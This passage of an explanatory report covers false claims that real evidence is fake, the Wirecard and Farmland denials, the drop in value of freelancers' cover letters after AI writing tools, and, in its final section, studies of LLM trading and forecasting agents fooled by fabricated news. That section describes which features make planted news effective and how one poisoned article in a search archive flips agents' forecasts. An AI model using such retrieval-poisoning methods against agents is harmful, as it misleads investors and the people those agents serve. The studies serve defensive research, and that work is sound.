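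Some denials are too vague to check. In October 2026, four days after riots in France, President Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that he did not say which images he meant. Some may well have been fake, but a denial that doesn't identify the fakes also casts doubt on genuine images.

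People sometimes dismiss true evidence as fake without anyone lying to them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes one deepfake allegation that served to protect a politician's reputation, and other cases in which people mistook authentic footage for a deepfake because it contradicted what they wanted to believe.

### Why a false denial gains force as fakes spread

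Suppose 1,000 damaging recordings come out in a year and 10 of them are fake. Everyone who appears in a fake denies it, and so do half of the people in the genuine recordings. The public then hears 505 denials, of which 495 are false. A recording is still 98% likely to be genuine after its subject has denied it.

Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 recordings are fake. All 200 victims deny them, and so do 400 of the 800 people in genuine recordings. Only 400 of the 600 disputed recordings are genuine, so the probability is 67%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any share of fakes π and any proportion d of guilty people who lie:

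P(genuine, given a denial) = (1 − π) × d / ((1 − π) × d + π)

If a denial halves the odds that a recording is genuine, they fall from 99 to 1 to about 50 to 1 when 1% of recordings are fake, and from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1 when a fifth are. A guilty person who confesses is certain to be believed, so lying raises doubt about the recording from zero to about 2% in the first case and 33% in the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as this doubt, or one minus the probability that the recording is genuine.

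If every guilty person lied, the public would learn nothing from a denial, and the probability would go back up to 80%. The dividend therefore shrinks as more guilty people lie, much as a forger's profit shrinks as more people forge, but it can't fall below the share of fakes.

Detection software can reduce the dividend. In the same example, suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. Among the recordings that pass, subjects deny 380 genuine ones and 20 fakes, so a disputed recording is 95% likely to be genuine. But the detector also flags 40 genuine recordings, and their subjects are much better off than before, because a disputed recording that was flagged is only 10% likely to be genuine.

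Unaided viewers do far worse than this detector. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 video clips, half of them real and half made with recent AI tools, and were right 60% of the time. They mistook real footage for AI in 36% of cases and recognized clips generated from a text description as AI in 43%. If one clip in five is generated this way, a viewer's verdict of "fake" raises the probability that the clip is AI-made only from 20% to 23%.

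The study also reports that viewers were biased towards assuming clips were synthetic, but its averages imply that they called about 47% of the clips AI-made, when half actually were. They seem to have been guessing more than distrusting everything.

Signed originals could disprove false claims that a recording is fake, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that people could then dismiss unsigned recordings more convincingly.

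### Five experiments with real scandals

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether false denials work. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some read a transcript and others watched a video of about ten seconds. The researchers then randomly chose which response, if any, the politician appeared to have given.

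Two of the responses were false claims of misinformation. One cast doubt on information in general, telling participants that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there" (Williamson, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*). The other rallied supporters by presenting the story as an attack by opponents who would say anything. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into an index.

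| False claim and date | Gain in support, scandal in text | Gain in support, scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| Casting doubt, February 2021 | 0.19 | not distinguishable from zero |
| Casting doubt, November 2022 | 0.24 | not distinguishable from zero |
| Rallying supporters, February 2021 | 0.15 | not distinguishable from zero |
| Rallying supporters, November 2022 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

*Gains in standard deviations, compared with a politician who did not respond, from the two experiments of Schiff and colleagues that used both text and video.*

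A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a typical participant past about 8% of the others in the ranking of support. In February 2021, 44% of participants who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. That share was 32% to 34% among those who saw the politician falsely call the story misinformation. In November 2022, the corresponding shares were 58% and 49%.

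Schiff and colleagues expected each strategy to work on a different group, but both worked on nearly everyone. Rallying raised support by 0.28 among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among those of the other party.

The denial may have raised support by making participants doubt the scandal, or only because they liked a politician who fought back. Three of the experiments found no clear effect on belief. The fifth asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who agreed fell from 44% to about 36%. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the denial cut the odds that the scandal was true by 28%. Participants reacted as if a guilty politician were almost three quarters as likely to deny a story as an innocent one, which seems a reasonable guess. Support also rose in experiments where belief did not measurably fall, so doubt was probably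 only part of the explanation.

A further experiment compared claims of misinformation with apologies and with plain denials that didn't mention misinformation. Claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologizing did. It also did slightly better than a plain denial, but chance could explain that difference. Politicians have always been able to deny things, so the experiment doesn't establish that the fear of fakes has made lying more effective. Plain denials may also work better now than they did before deepfakes existed, but nobody ran the same test then.

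General trust in the media did not fall when a politician dismissed evidence as misinformation instead of staying silent. Only 23% to 33% of participants trusted the media to begin with, so trust had little room to fall. Each participant also saw only one or two false claims. By contrast, the spillover on Seeking Alpha followed a scandal involving hundreds of articles.

In one of the experiments, some participants also read a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim, and the gain in support disappeared. This evidence is limited because the gain in that experiment was unusually small (0.08 standard deviations) and barely distinguishable from zero even before the fact-check.

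### Denying a video

The weak results for video may no longer hold. Schiff and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2022, before the public had good tools for making video. Between their first and last video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes dropped from 22% to 8%, and in the last one a false denial of video worked for the first time. That experiment also came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling ran high, and drew on a different pool of participants, so wider awareness is only one possible cause. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), by the same three researchers, warns that false claims might become more effective as awareness grows.

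Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) give another reason in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. Participants in the American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. In their own experiment, Grohmann and colleagues showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, along with the allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

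On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim, compared with about 3.0 for both after the apology. The difference is about one standard deviation, ten times what Schiff and colleagues found for text. Participants who read the claim also thought it more likely that somebody had manipulated the video. Trust in the media again did not change.

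Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of this gain, according to the analysis by Grohmann and colleagues. The rest probably reflects how badly participants reacted to an apology for being drunk at work. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it doesn't show how much a deepfake claim helps compared with saying nothing. The American experiments found little benefit in that comparison.

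Participants rated one of the two genuine videos at 4.1, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant manipulated, even after reading an apology in which the person in the video confirmed it was real.

In a separate experiment, Marquart and a co-author showed participants an authentic video message and an accusation that it was misinformation. The accusation made the video less credible, and the effect remained three days later among the 788 people who returned. Participants' views on the policy in question did not change. Fewer people believed the harsher accusation of deliberate disinformation than the milder one.

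These experiments suggest that people can be persuaded to doubt genuine video, although no one has shown that a denial works much better than silence. Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, so even this recent test predates the tools that fooled viewers in *Synthetic Realities*. Survey participants also lose nothing by being wrong, so investors, who can lose money, have more reason to check a denial before believing it.

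### Wirecard, 2019 to 2020

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard staff had suspected an executive in Singapore of using forged contracts. Wirecard called the report false and defamatory. It later accused the newspaper of working with short sellers, traders who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Like the politicians in the experiments, Wirecard both denied the report outright and blamed enemies.

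| Date | Event | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2019 | First *Financial Times* report; Wirecard denies it | €167 | €145 |
| 18 February 2019 | The regulator BaFin bans new short positions in Wirecard for two months | €100 | €115 |
| 15 October 2019 | The newspaper publishes internal documents that point to inflated sales and profits; Wirecard denies this too | €140 | €122 |
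| 28 April 2020 | KPMG, which Wirecard had hired for a special audit, reports that it could not verify much of the business | €132 | €97 |
| 18 June 2020 | The auditor EY refuses to approve the accounts because €1.9 billion is missing | €104 | €40 |
| 25 June 2020 | Wirecard files for insolvency | €12 | under €4 |

*Approximate closing prices on the trading day before each event and on the day itself.*

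The missing €1.9 billion was supposed to be in two Philippine banks. The banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents showing the balances were forgeries. Wirecard had dismissed authentic evidence as false and defended its accounts with forgeries.

Wirecard's share price took more than 16 months to reflect the truth, whereas the market took minutes after the AP hoax. Anybody could ask the White House whether there had been an explosion, but only Wirecard and its auditors could ask the banks for the company's balances.

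Short sellers who worked out the truth early could easily have lost money. A trader who sold borrowed shares at about €100 in mid-February 2019 was down 40% by mid-October, when the price was €140. After the KPMG report in April 2020, the trader would have roughly broken even, before counting 14 months of fees for borrowing the shares.

BaFin's ban made it harder to act on doubts, and the shares rose about 15% on the day it began. Part of the rise may have come from the ban taking some sellers out of the market, and part from traders inferring that the regulator thought the accusations were false. The price alone doesn't show how much each contributed. In April, BaFin strengthened the impression that it disbelieved the accusations by filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists, whom prosecutors cleared in 2020.

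The 13% fall in Wirecard's shares on the day of the first report can't measure how far investors believed the company's denial. Wirecard responded that same day, so the fall combines the effects of the accusation and the denial. The usual calculation treats the fall as q × D, where q is the probability investors gave to the report being true and D is the fall they would expect if it were. It can't recover q here because nobody knew D. If a true report meant that the shares were worthless, a 13% fall implies that q was only 0.13. But the first report concerned suspicious contracts in a single office. A trader could have believed all of it and still expected only a fine and some embarrassment, worth perhaps 13% of the company.

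On 26 March 2019, Wirecard published its own summary of an outside law firm's investigation and said the findings had no material effect on its accounts. The shares rose by more than a fifth, adding over €2 billion to the company's value. Traders evidently found the summary more convincing than a bare denial. But some buyers may have been short sellers buying back shares to limit their losses, so the rise may not all reflect belief in the summary.

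Over the rest of that year, Wirecard used its restored credibility to raise €900 million from bonds sold to an affiliate of the Japanese investor SoftBank and another €500 million from an ordinary bond issue. These sums may be the best measure of what the denials were worth, because lenders would hardly have provided them if they had believed the newspaper. The deals also made the denials more believable, since other investors could take SoftBank's involvement as a sign that somebody had checked.

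Wirecard's share price before the collapse shows that many investors still doubted the accusations or thought them exaggerated. On 17 June 2020 the shares traded at €104, 62% of the €167 they had been worth before the first report. If an honest Wirecard had still been worth €167 a share and a fraudulent one nothing, the price implied a 38% chance of fraud. But Wirecard had reported fast growth since then, so an honest company might have been worth more, which would make the implied chance higher.

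The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants began in Munich in December 2022 and is still going on. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) calls it Germany's biggest fraud case since 1945 and reports that it will have taken more than 300 hearing days. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, and Braun wants to speak for a whole day before then, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026) reports that he has spent more than six years in pre-trial detention.

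Braun says that Jan Marsalek, a former manager who is still on the run, deceived him. In September the judges disputed that account in detail, and a long prison sentence became more likely, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). MOZ's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reports that about 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back.

### Farmland Partners, where the denial was true

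Half a year before the first Wirecard report, Rota Fortunae published an article attacking Farmland Partners' earnings. He claimed that Farmland lent money to tenants who handed it back as rent. Farmland denied this and sued him. When he settled the lawsuit in June 2021, he conceded that important claims in the article were wrong and agreed to pay the company several times what he had earned from the trade.

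Farmland lost about 40% of its value in one day, and Wirecard lost about as much in just over two weeks. Both companies denied the accusations and blamed short sellers. Both also sued, though only Farmland was honest. Wirecard took the *Financial Times* to court in March 2019. A guilty company risks little by suing if it expects years to pass before a judge looks at the evidence, and in the meantime the lawsuit makes it look confident. In Spence's terms, the signal costs a dishonest firm no more than an honest one, so traders can't use it to tell them apart.

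Farmland's denial was true, but its shares took more than two years to return to roughly their old level, and other factors also affected the price in that time. Prices recover fully within days after most false headlines, but a recovery that fast would have required traders to check loans and leases that outsiders couldn't easily see.

Experiments with fabricated scandals have found similar lasting harm to innocent politicians. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed some of 2,085 participants fake reports of a politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Fake videos seriously damaged the politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that fact-checks reduce belief in such videos but don't undo all the harm. Rota Fortunae did his damage with text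 alone, so the greater effect of video may not carry over to investors, who study the details of an accusation.

A trader who can't tell true denials from false ones can still work out when buying is profitable on average. Buying after a 40% fall earns 67% if the denial is true and the price returns to its old level, but loses everything if the denial is false and the company collapses. Such purchases break even when 60% of denials are true, so a 40% fall is the right size if four in ten accusations of this kind are correct and destroy the company.

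Two cases can't establish the real proportion. The economist Owen Lamont studied a larger group, American companies that had fought short sellers with lawsuits, threats and similar measures. Over the following year their shares did worse than expected by about 2% a month, roughly a fifth in total, so investors had on average trusted these companies too much. Lamont argues that such measures discourage short selling, as BaFin's ban did, so the price reflects too little of what the doubters know.

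## Cover letters on Freelancer.com after AI could write them

Investors could learn little from Wirecard's lawsuit, because a dishonest company could sue as easily as an honest one. Job applications lost value in a similar way after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A program could now write a tailored cover letter in seconds, whereas applicants previously had to read the advertisement and think about it. Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs, kept detailed records throughout, so economists could estimate in dollars what a good letter was worth to an applicant before and after the change.

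### How freelancers compete for a job

An employer on Freelancer.com posts a task, such as repairing a website. Each applicant sends a short written proposal and a bid, the price they would charge. The site ranks applicants mainly by their reviews and past jobs. The employer can see all of this and hires one applicant or nobody. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them.

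Before ChatGPT, the average proposal was 89 words long, and applicants took about a minute and a half to read the job post and write it. Even this small effort could be a useful signal, because freelancers had to repeat it for many jobs. The average job drew 29 applications, and Galdin and Silbert's model implies that about 41% of jobs ended in a hire. An applicant therefore had to send about 70 proposals on average to win one job, spending about an hour and three quarters to get about $110 of work.

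In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the member's profile. Employers can't see who used it. Applicants used the button for 14% of the later applications in the sample, and nobody knows how many used ChatGPT on their own.

To compare proposals from before and after AI could write them, Galdin and Silbert used Llama 4 Maverick, a language model made by Meta, to score each one 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions concerned fit, such as whether the applicant had read the post and understood how hard the task was. The other four concerned general quality, such as clear English and evidence of experience. They counted the fit questions double and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. A proposal that differed by less than 4% from another by the same applicant scored zero on the fit questions. In a test on a small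 sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

Galdin and Silbert needed a scale for scoring proposals that meant the same thing before and after AI could write them. Training a program to recognise winning proposals would have been simpler, but which proposals win depends on what employers believe at the time.

### What a better proposal was worth

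Galdin and Silbert estimated how much an applicant's chance of being hired rose with a higher score and with a lower bid. Comparing the two gives the value of a better proposal in dollars. Every figure in this table comes from real applications.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of one more point | $9.21 | $3.30 |
| Value of a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
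| Extra chance of a five-star completion for three more points | 5 percentage points | none |
| Value of a reputation score one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |

*Dollar values are the cut in a bid that would have raised the chance of being hired by as much. They cover only applications that the employer probably looked at. The values per point and the chances per three points follow from Galdin and Silbert's estimates.*

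The value of improving a proposal by one standard deviation fell by $10.82, or 42%. The value of a single point fell more, by 64%, but scores had spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points. The decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared and continued after the site added its AI writing button. Scoring three points higher initially raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%, but by the end it raised that chance by about 10%.

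Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to pay for a better proposal, because hired workers whose proposals scored three points higher were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024 that link had disappeared. The later estimate uses only 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 earlier, but it is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one.

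Some applicants still took care, and the time they spent on an application predicted a five-star completion almost as well as before. Employers can't see that time, but they used to be able to judge it from the proposal, because proposals that took longer scored higher. Among proposals written with the site's AI writing button, those that took longer scored lower. These proposals averaged 11.9 points, more than twice the old average, so the best-looking proposals were the most open to doubt.

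If scores no longer predicted good work, employers should have stopped paying for them, but they still valued a better proposal at $14.85. They may have been slow to learn, or may have valued something that five-star ratings miss. Applicants who used the button were also more likely to be hired than others whose proposals scored the same, by about as much as if they had bid $23 less. Part of that advantage may come from differences between paying members and everyone else.

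### Working out ability from effort

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT to find out who loses a job when proposals stop being informative, which the table doesn't show.

1. Applicants know their own ability and the lowest price they would accept. They choose a bid and how long to write. As in Spence's theory, effort costs able applicants less.
2. More writing time produces a higher score on average, with some luck.
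3. The employer sees the score, the bid, and the applicant's country, reputation and time of arrival. From these the employer estimates ability and picks the best offer, or hires nobody.
4. The researchers assume that all applicants made the choices that suited them best, and work backwards to each one's ability and lowest price.

To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose a bid of $140 gives an applicant a 2% chance of the job, and each extra dollar cuts that chance by 0.02 percentage points. Bidding a dollar more would gain her two cents on average from the higher price, but lose her 0.02% of her profit on the job. If $140 is her best bid, the gain and loss must be equal, so her profit must be $100 and her lowest price $40. If another minute of writing would raise her chance by 0.2 percentage points, it would bring in 20 cents on average, and she stops when that no longer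 makes up for the effort. An applicant who writes for four minutes in the same situation must find writing easier than one who stops after a minute, and is therefore more able in the model.

Ability in this model means whatever makes people willing to spend time on a proposal. Time spent on proposals was linked to five-star completions, which suggests that this ability matters for the work, but an excellent programmer who hates writing proposals would count as less able. Employers valued an extra standard deviation of ability at about $52, and valued an applicant at the 80th percentile $97 more than one at the 20th. The correlation between a proposal's score and the applicant's ability was 0.55, so proposals were informative but far from conclusive.

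### The market without proposals

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without proposals. Applicants chose only a bid, and employers judged their ability by country, reputation and time of arrival.

| Simulated outcome | Change when proposals disappear |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the top fifth by ability | −19% |
| Hiring of the bottom fifth by ability | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5%, from $108.02 to $102.68 |
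| Share of jobs that end in a hire | −1.5%, from 40.9% to 40.2% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

*Workers' surplus is pay above the lowest price they would accept, minus the cost of writing. Employers' surplus is the value of the hire minus the pay.*

Able workers lose partly because employers can't pick them out, and partly because the lowest price they will accept tends to be higher, so they can't easily underbid the rest. Applicants in the top fifth for both ability and minimum price lost the most, with 24% fewer hires. Those with the least ability and the highest minimum prices got 39% more hires, though from a low starting point.

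The total loss is small because employers pay less for the weaker workers they get, and nobody spends time writing proposals. The $25.67 does not measure a proposal's value to society, because improving one applicant's chance of being hired mostly reduced the chances of others.

The simulated change is more drastic than anything yet observed, since proposals still had some value in 2024. The simulation also leaves out AI's other effects, such as help with the coding itself. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, describes another possible outcome, in which letters stay informative but take more work to write. If weaker applicants can easily write a good letter, able ones must write a far better one to stand out. The extra work can outweigh the time AI saves, so welfare can fall even though employers still learn who is able.

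### Whether reviews can replace letters

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of Freelancer.com's button for writing cover letters with AI, using 5.5 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured how closely a letter fitted a job by how many distinctive words it shared with the job post. Weaker writers improved their letters most. Using the button raised the chance of a callback, meaning that the employer started a private chat, by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. That estimate is borderline significant, and the effect of having access to the button faded after two months.

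Applicants used the AI button for only 17% of all letters, yet the link between a letter's fit with the job and callbacks fell by 51%, and the link with job offers fell by 79%. In Cui and colleagues' model, employers mark down each letter by the boost that AI gives multiplied by the probability that the applicant used it, so applicants who wrote their own letters suffer too.

Suppose half of applicants use an AI tool that adds one point to a letter's score, and that ability and luck are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. Without the tool, an employer would expect the writer of a letter one point above average to have ability half a point above average. With the tool in use, there is a 56% chance that AI helped with the same letter, and the writer's expected ability drops to 0.22 points above average, so an applicant who wrote it without AI loses more than half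 the credit.

Employers turned instead to the site's ranking, which is based on past reviews. The ranking became 5% better at predicting callbacks but no better at predicting offers. This shift is small, and the ranking also affects whom employers notice because it determines whose application appears at the top of the page. Galdin and Silbert report a larger change, with the value of a higher reputation score rising from $28 to $46 and the value of a better proposal falling.

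Reviews may be worth more to applicants without replacing the information employers lost. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals used to reveal. Reviews may reflect other skills, though, and employers valued highly rated workers about $87 more than newcomers with the same bid and expected ability.

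Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed task, and suggest that reviews partly replaced the information lost from the letters. But the share of jobs filled is a poor test of whether reviews did so, because in the simulated market without proposals it fell by only 1.5% while hiring shifted considerably from able workers to less able ones.

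More recent data from Upwork, a rival site, suggest that the shift towards track records may not last. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers from 2021 to March 2026 and measured how well their profiles, including education, experience and reputation, predicted how many contracts they won. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, the importance of this information fell by about 7.8% relative to unexposed work, and the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. The effects were largest towards the end of the period. Employers may care less about who does a job if AI makes everyone's output similar. The study had most profile details only as they stood in March 2026 and did not include proposals, so its results don't directly contradict those from Freelancer.com.

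### Recruiters who know which letters AI helped write

On Freelancer.com, employers had to guess who had used AI. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested what happens when recruiters know. They first asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT, and recruiters from the four companies graded the letters without knowing this.

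Access to ChatGPT raised students' cover letter grades by 0.22 standard deviations on average and by 0.32 among the weakest letters, with most of the gains in the opening and closing paragraphs. Recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation, which did not measurably improve, and they were no more likely to offer an interview. With 137 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The students used the free version of ChatGPT from early 2024, and newer models may write about motivation more convincingly.

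The researchers then gave 401 other recruiters five letters each, drawn from a set of twelve. They told some recruiters nothing about AI, others only that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters, and others which letters it had helped with. Recruiters who had to guess were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Recruiters who knew which letters were written without AI rated the best of those about 0.25 standard deviations higher than recruiters who knew only that some letters were AI-assisted, and were more likely to offer the writers an interview. Recruiters with no information rated these letters in between. Ratings of the AI-assisted letters did not differ significantly between the first two groups. General suspicion seems to have lowered the ratings of good writers somewhat, and reliable information seems to have restored them, though the test included only two of the best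 unaided letters.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues also simulated a job market in which the best companies compete for the best graduates. AI-written letters reduced the simulated market's efficiency by up to 0.8%, close to the 1% that Galdin and Silbert found in a very different market.

### Checking a worker and checking a headline

Traders and employers face some of the same difficulties. Recruiters recognised AI writing no better than viewers recognised AI video. Imitations lowered the value of honest letters even though they were a minority, much as paid articles on Seeking Alpha reduced trading in response to honest ones. Both traders and employers also turned to track records, which put newcomers at a disadvantage.

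The remedies differ because an AI-written proposal need not contain anything false. The freelancer named on it did send it, and the experience it lists may be real. Employers would learn almost nothing new from a signature that confirmed the sender, because they want to know how much thought the applicant put into the proposal.

Hiring mistakes are also not corrected over time the way prices are when traders bet against a false headline. Nobody can bet against a freelancer's ability, and an employer sees how the hired worker performs but never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. The $15 or $25 attached to a proposal is therefore closer to a lasting change in how employers choose than to a price shock that fades.

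Employers can still pay to test ability. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that Galdin suggests live tests for valuable jobs and hiring someone to do the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. On a $108 job, such a trial would cost about $11 per applicant. Trying two applicants would cost about $22, which looks cheap next to the $97 difference in value between a strong and a weak applicant, if a tenth of the job is enough to tell them apart.

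In Vaccari's model, more supervised testing does not always help employers, because AI companies respond to it. A company can sell its tool to able applicants who want to stand out or to weaker ones who want to pass as able. Modest use of supervised tests leaves able applicants with less need for polished letters, so the company may earn more by serving weaker applicants, and employers can end up knowing less than before. Imitation stops once the tests are demanding enough to deter weaker applicants on their own.

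Trials would help newcomers most, because they have no reviews to show. For the jobs Galdin and Silbert studied, the share of applicants who had never won a job on the site rose from 71% before ChatGPT to 84% afterwards.

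## Trading programs that read fabricated news

Programs wrote the letters that employers read on Freelancer.com, and in financial markets programs increasingly do the reading too. Some trade on what they read. If such a program fails to detect that a report is fabricated, it can place an order before any person has seen the report.

### From forecasting prices to placing orders

Some trading programs were already reading news when hackers took over the AP's Twitter account in 2013. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since let anyone do this. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) reported that these models are good at forecasting price movements from headlines. In the paper's simulated stock market, models placed their own orders, and prices moved towards the value of the shares but also formed bubbles.

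In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. A connected agent can spend only the money the customer puts in a separate account, and the customer gets a notification after each trade. Robinhood warns customers that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents.

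By late September Robinhood was offering all of its roughly 29 million customers ready-made agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for their own agents. Agents carried out nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform, or about 200 per account, so the count probably includes requests for prices and other data as well as orders. Customers can limit the size of trades or insist on approving each one, but Robinhood also advertises strategies that run overnight, when the owner is asleep and can't approve anything. The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let users connect agents.

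### How often a fake changed the decision

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how easily fabricated news can change a trading agent's decisions. They built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it price data and news for 15 American stocks and recorded whether it chose to buy, sell or hold. Then they added a fabricated item to the news and asked again.

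The study covers about 10,000 decisions. In its main comparison, fabricated news changed the agent's decision in 62% of 3,750 trials. Random variation can't explain this, because the decision never changed in 150 repeat runs without fabricated news. Text written to override the agent's instructions, the attack most security researchers study, succeeded in only 14% of trials. The agent's instructions were to act on news, so a false report could change its decision without violating them.

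The 62% includes cases in which the fake only cancelled a planned purchase or changed the number of shares. In a further test with fakes that imitated known kinds of market event, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the fake pointed. Specific false facts changed 79% of decisions, while vague claims about investors' mood changed 51%.

The two most effective fakes worked every time on all 15 stocks. To find out why, Wang and Saxena varied the wording of some effective fakes without changing the claim. When they removed the named source from one of them, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Removing the signs of urgency had the same effect, and describing a report as unconfirmed cut the rate by 60% to 80%.

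The fall to zero comes from only one claim about one stock, with five nearly identical repetitions of each version. Wang and Saxena also note that a study of forecasting programs found no effect from changing the claimed publisher. But other evidence suggests that presentation matters. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) changed only the wording of a company's layoff announcement in simulated markets. With an explanatory text, agents running on models from the French company Mistral traded on 75% of their opportunities instead of 14%.

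Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tried three such arrangements on eight of the stocks.

| Arrangement | Who reads and who trades | Share of decisions the fake changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent reads the news and trades | 75% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to the trader | 28% |
| Hub | Three analysts report to a coordinator, who sums up for the trader | 9% |
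| Debate | Three analysts discuss the news in two rounds, and the trader reads the discussion | 74% |

Debate did not help because all three analysts had read the same fake. Their agreement looked like confirmation but added no evidence, just as Reuters added none to the tariff headline by repeating CNBC. In the hub, the trader received a cautious summary and usually did nothing. The coordinator would presumably tone down an equally dramatic genuine report too, but the experiment did not test that. Some of the hub's protection may therefore come from a general reluctance to act on surprising news, which would also slow its response to real news.

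Larger models were fooled less often, but still too often to be reliable. Five of the strongest fakes changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of those made by GPT-5, a 2025 model that reasons before it answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every fake that carried a warning label, but the same texts changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all of these models with newer ones.

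### One article in an archive of thousands

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested forecasting systems, which search the news and then predict an outcome, using five newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. The questions included 183 about stock returns and 308 from prediction markets, where people bet on sports, politics and economic figures. For each question, a model outside the test wrote one article about an invented event that favoured one outcome.

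In one set of tests, the researchers put this article among the five passages that the model read before forecasting. Of the forecasts that had disagreed with the fake article, 82% of those about stocks and 74% of the others switched to the side it supported. Some would have changed anyway, since 17% of opposing stock forecasts switched when the researchers simply ran the system again. The switch rate was lowest for sports, at 51%, and highest for politics, at 88%.

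A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions about stocks, compared with 64% for the fake. The researchers had tailored each fake to its question, while the genuine article was just a recent one that the system had not picked out itself, so the difference doesn't mean that models find fakes more persuasive than equally relevant true news.

In other tests, the fake was one of several thousand passages in an archive that the system searched. On 60 stock questions, a system that searched once found the fake in 17% of runs. The tests also included two leading systems rebuilt from published descriptions, the AIA Forecaster from the hedge fund Bridgewater and a Grok system from xAI. Each uses eight or more agents that run their own searches, and each found the fake in about 90% of runs. The fake reversed 33% of opposing stock forecasts in the AIA system and 41% in the Grok system.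 On political questions, it reversed 63% and 74%, respectively. Wide searching usually improves a forecast, but here it also made the system far more likely to find the fake.

In the tests where the model always read the fabricated news, it predicted the direction of stock returns correctly 52% of the time, compared with 48% without it. An owner who checked only the average accuracy would not have noticed a problem. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the fabricated news pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way, so the model had become about as accurate as the forger's guess about the direction of returns.

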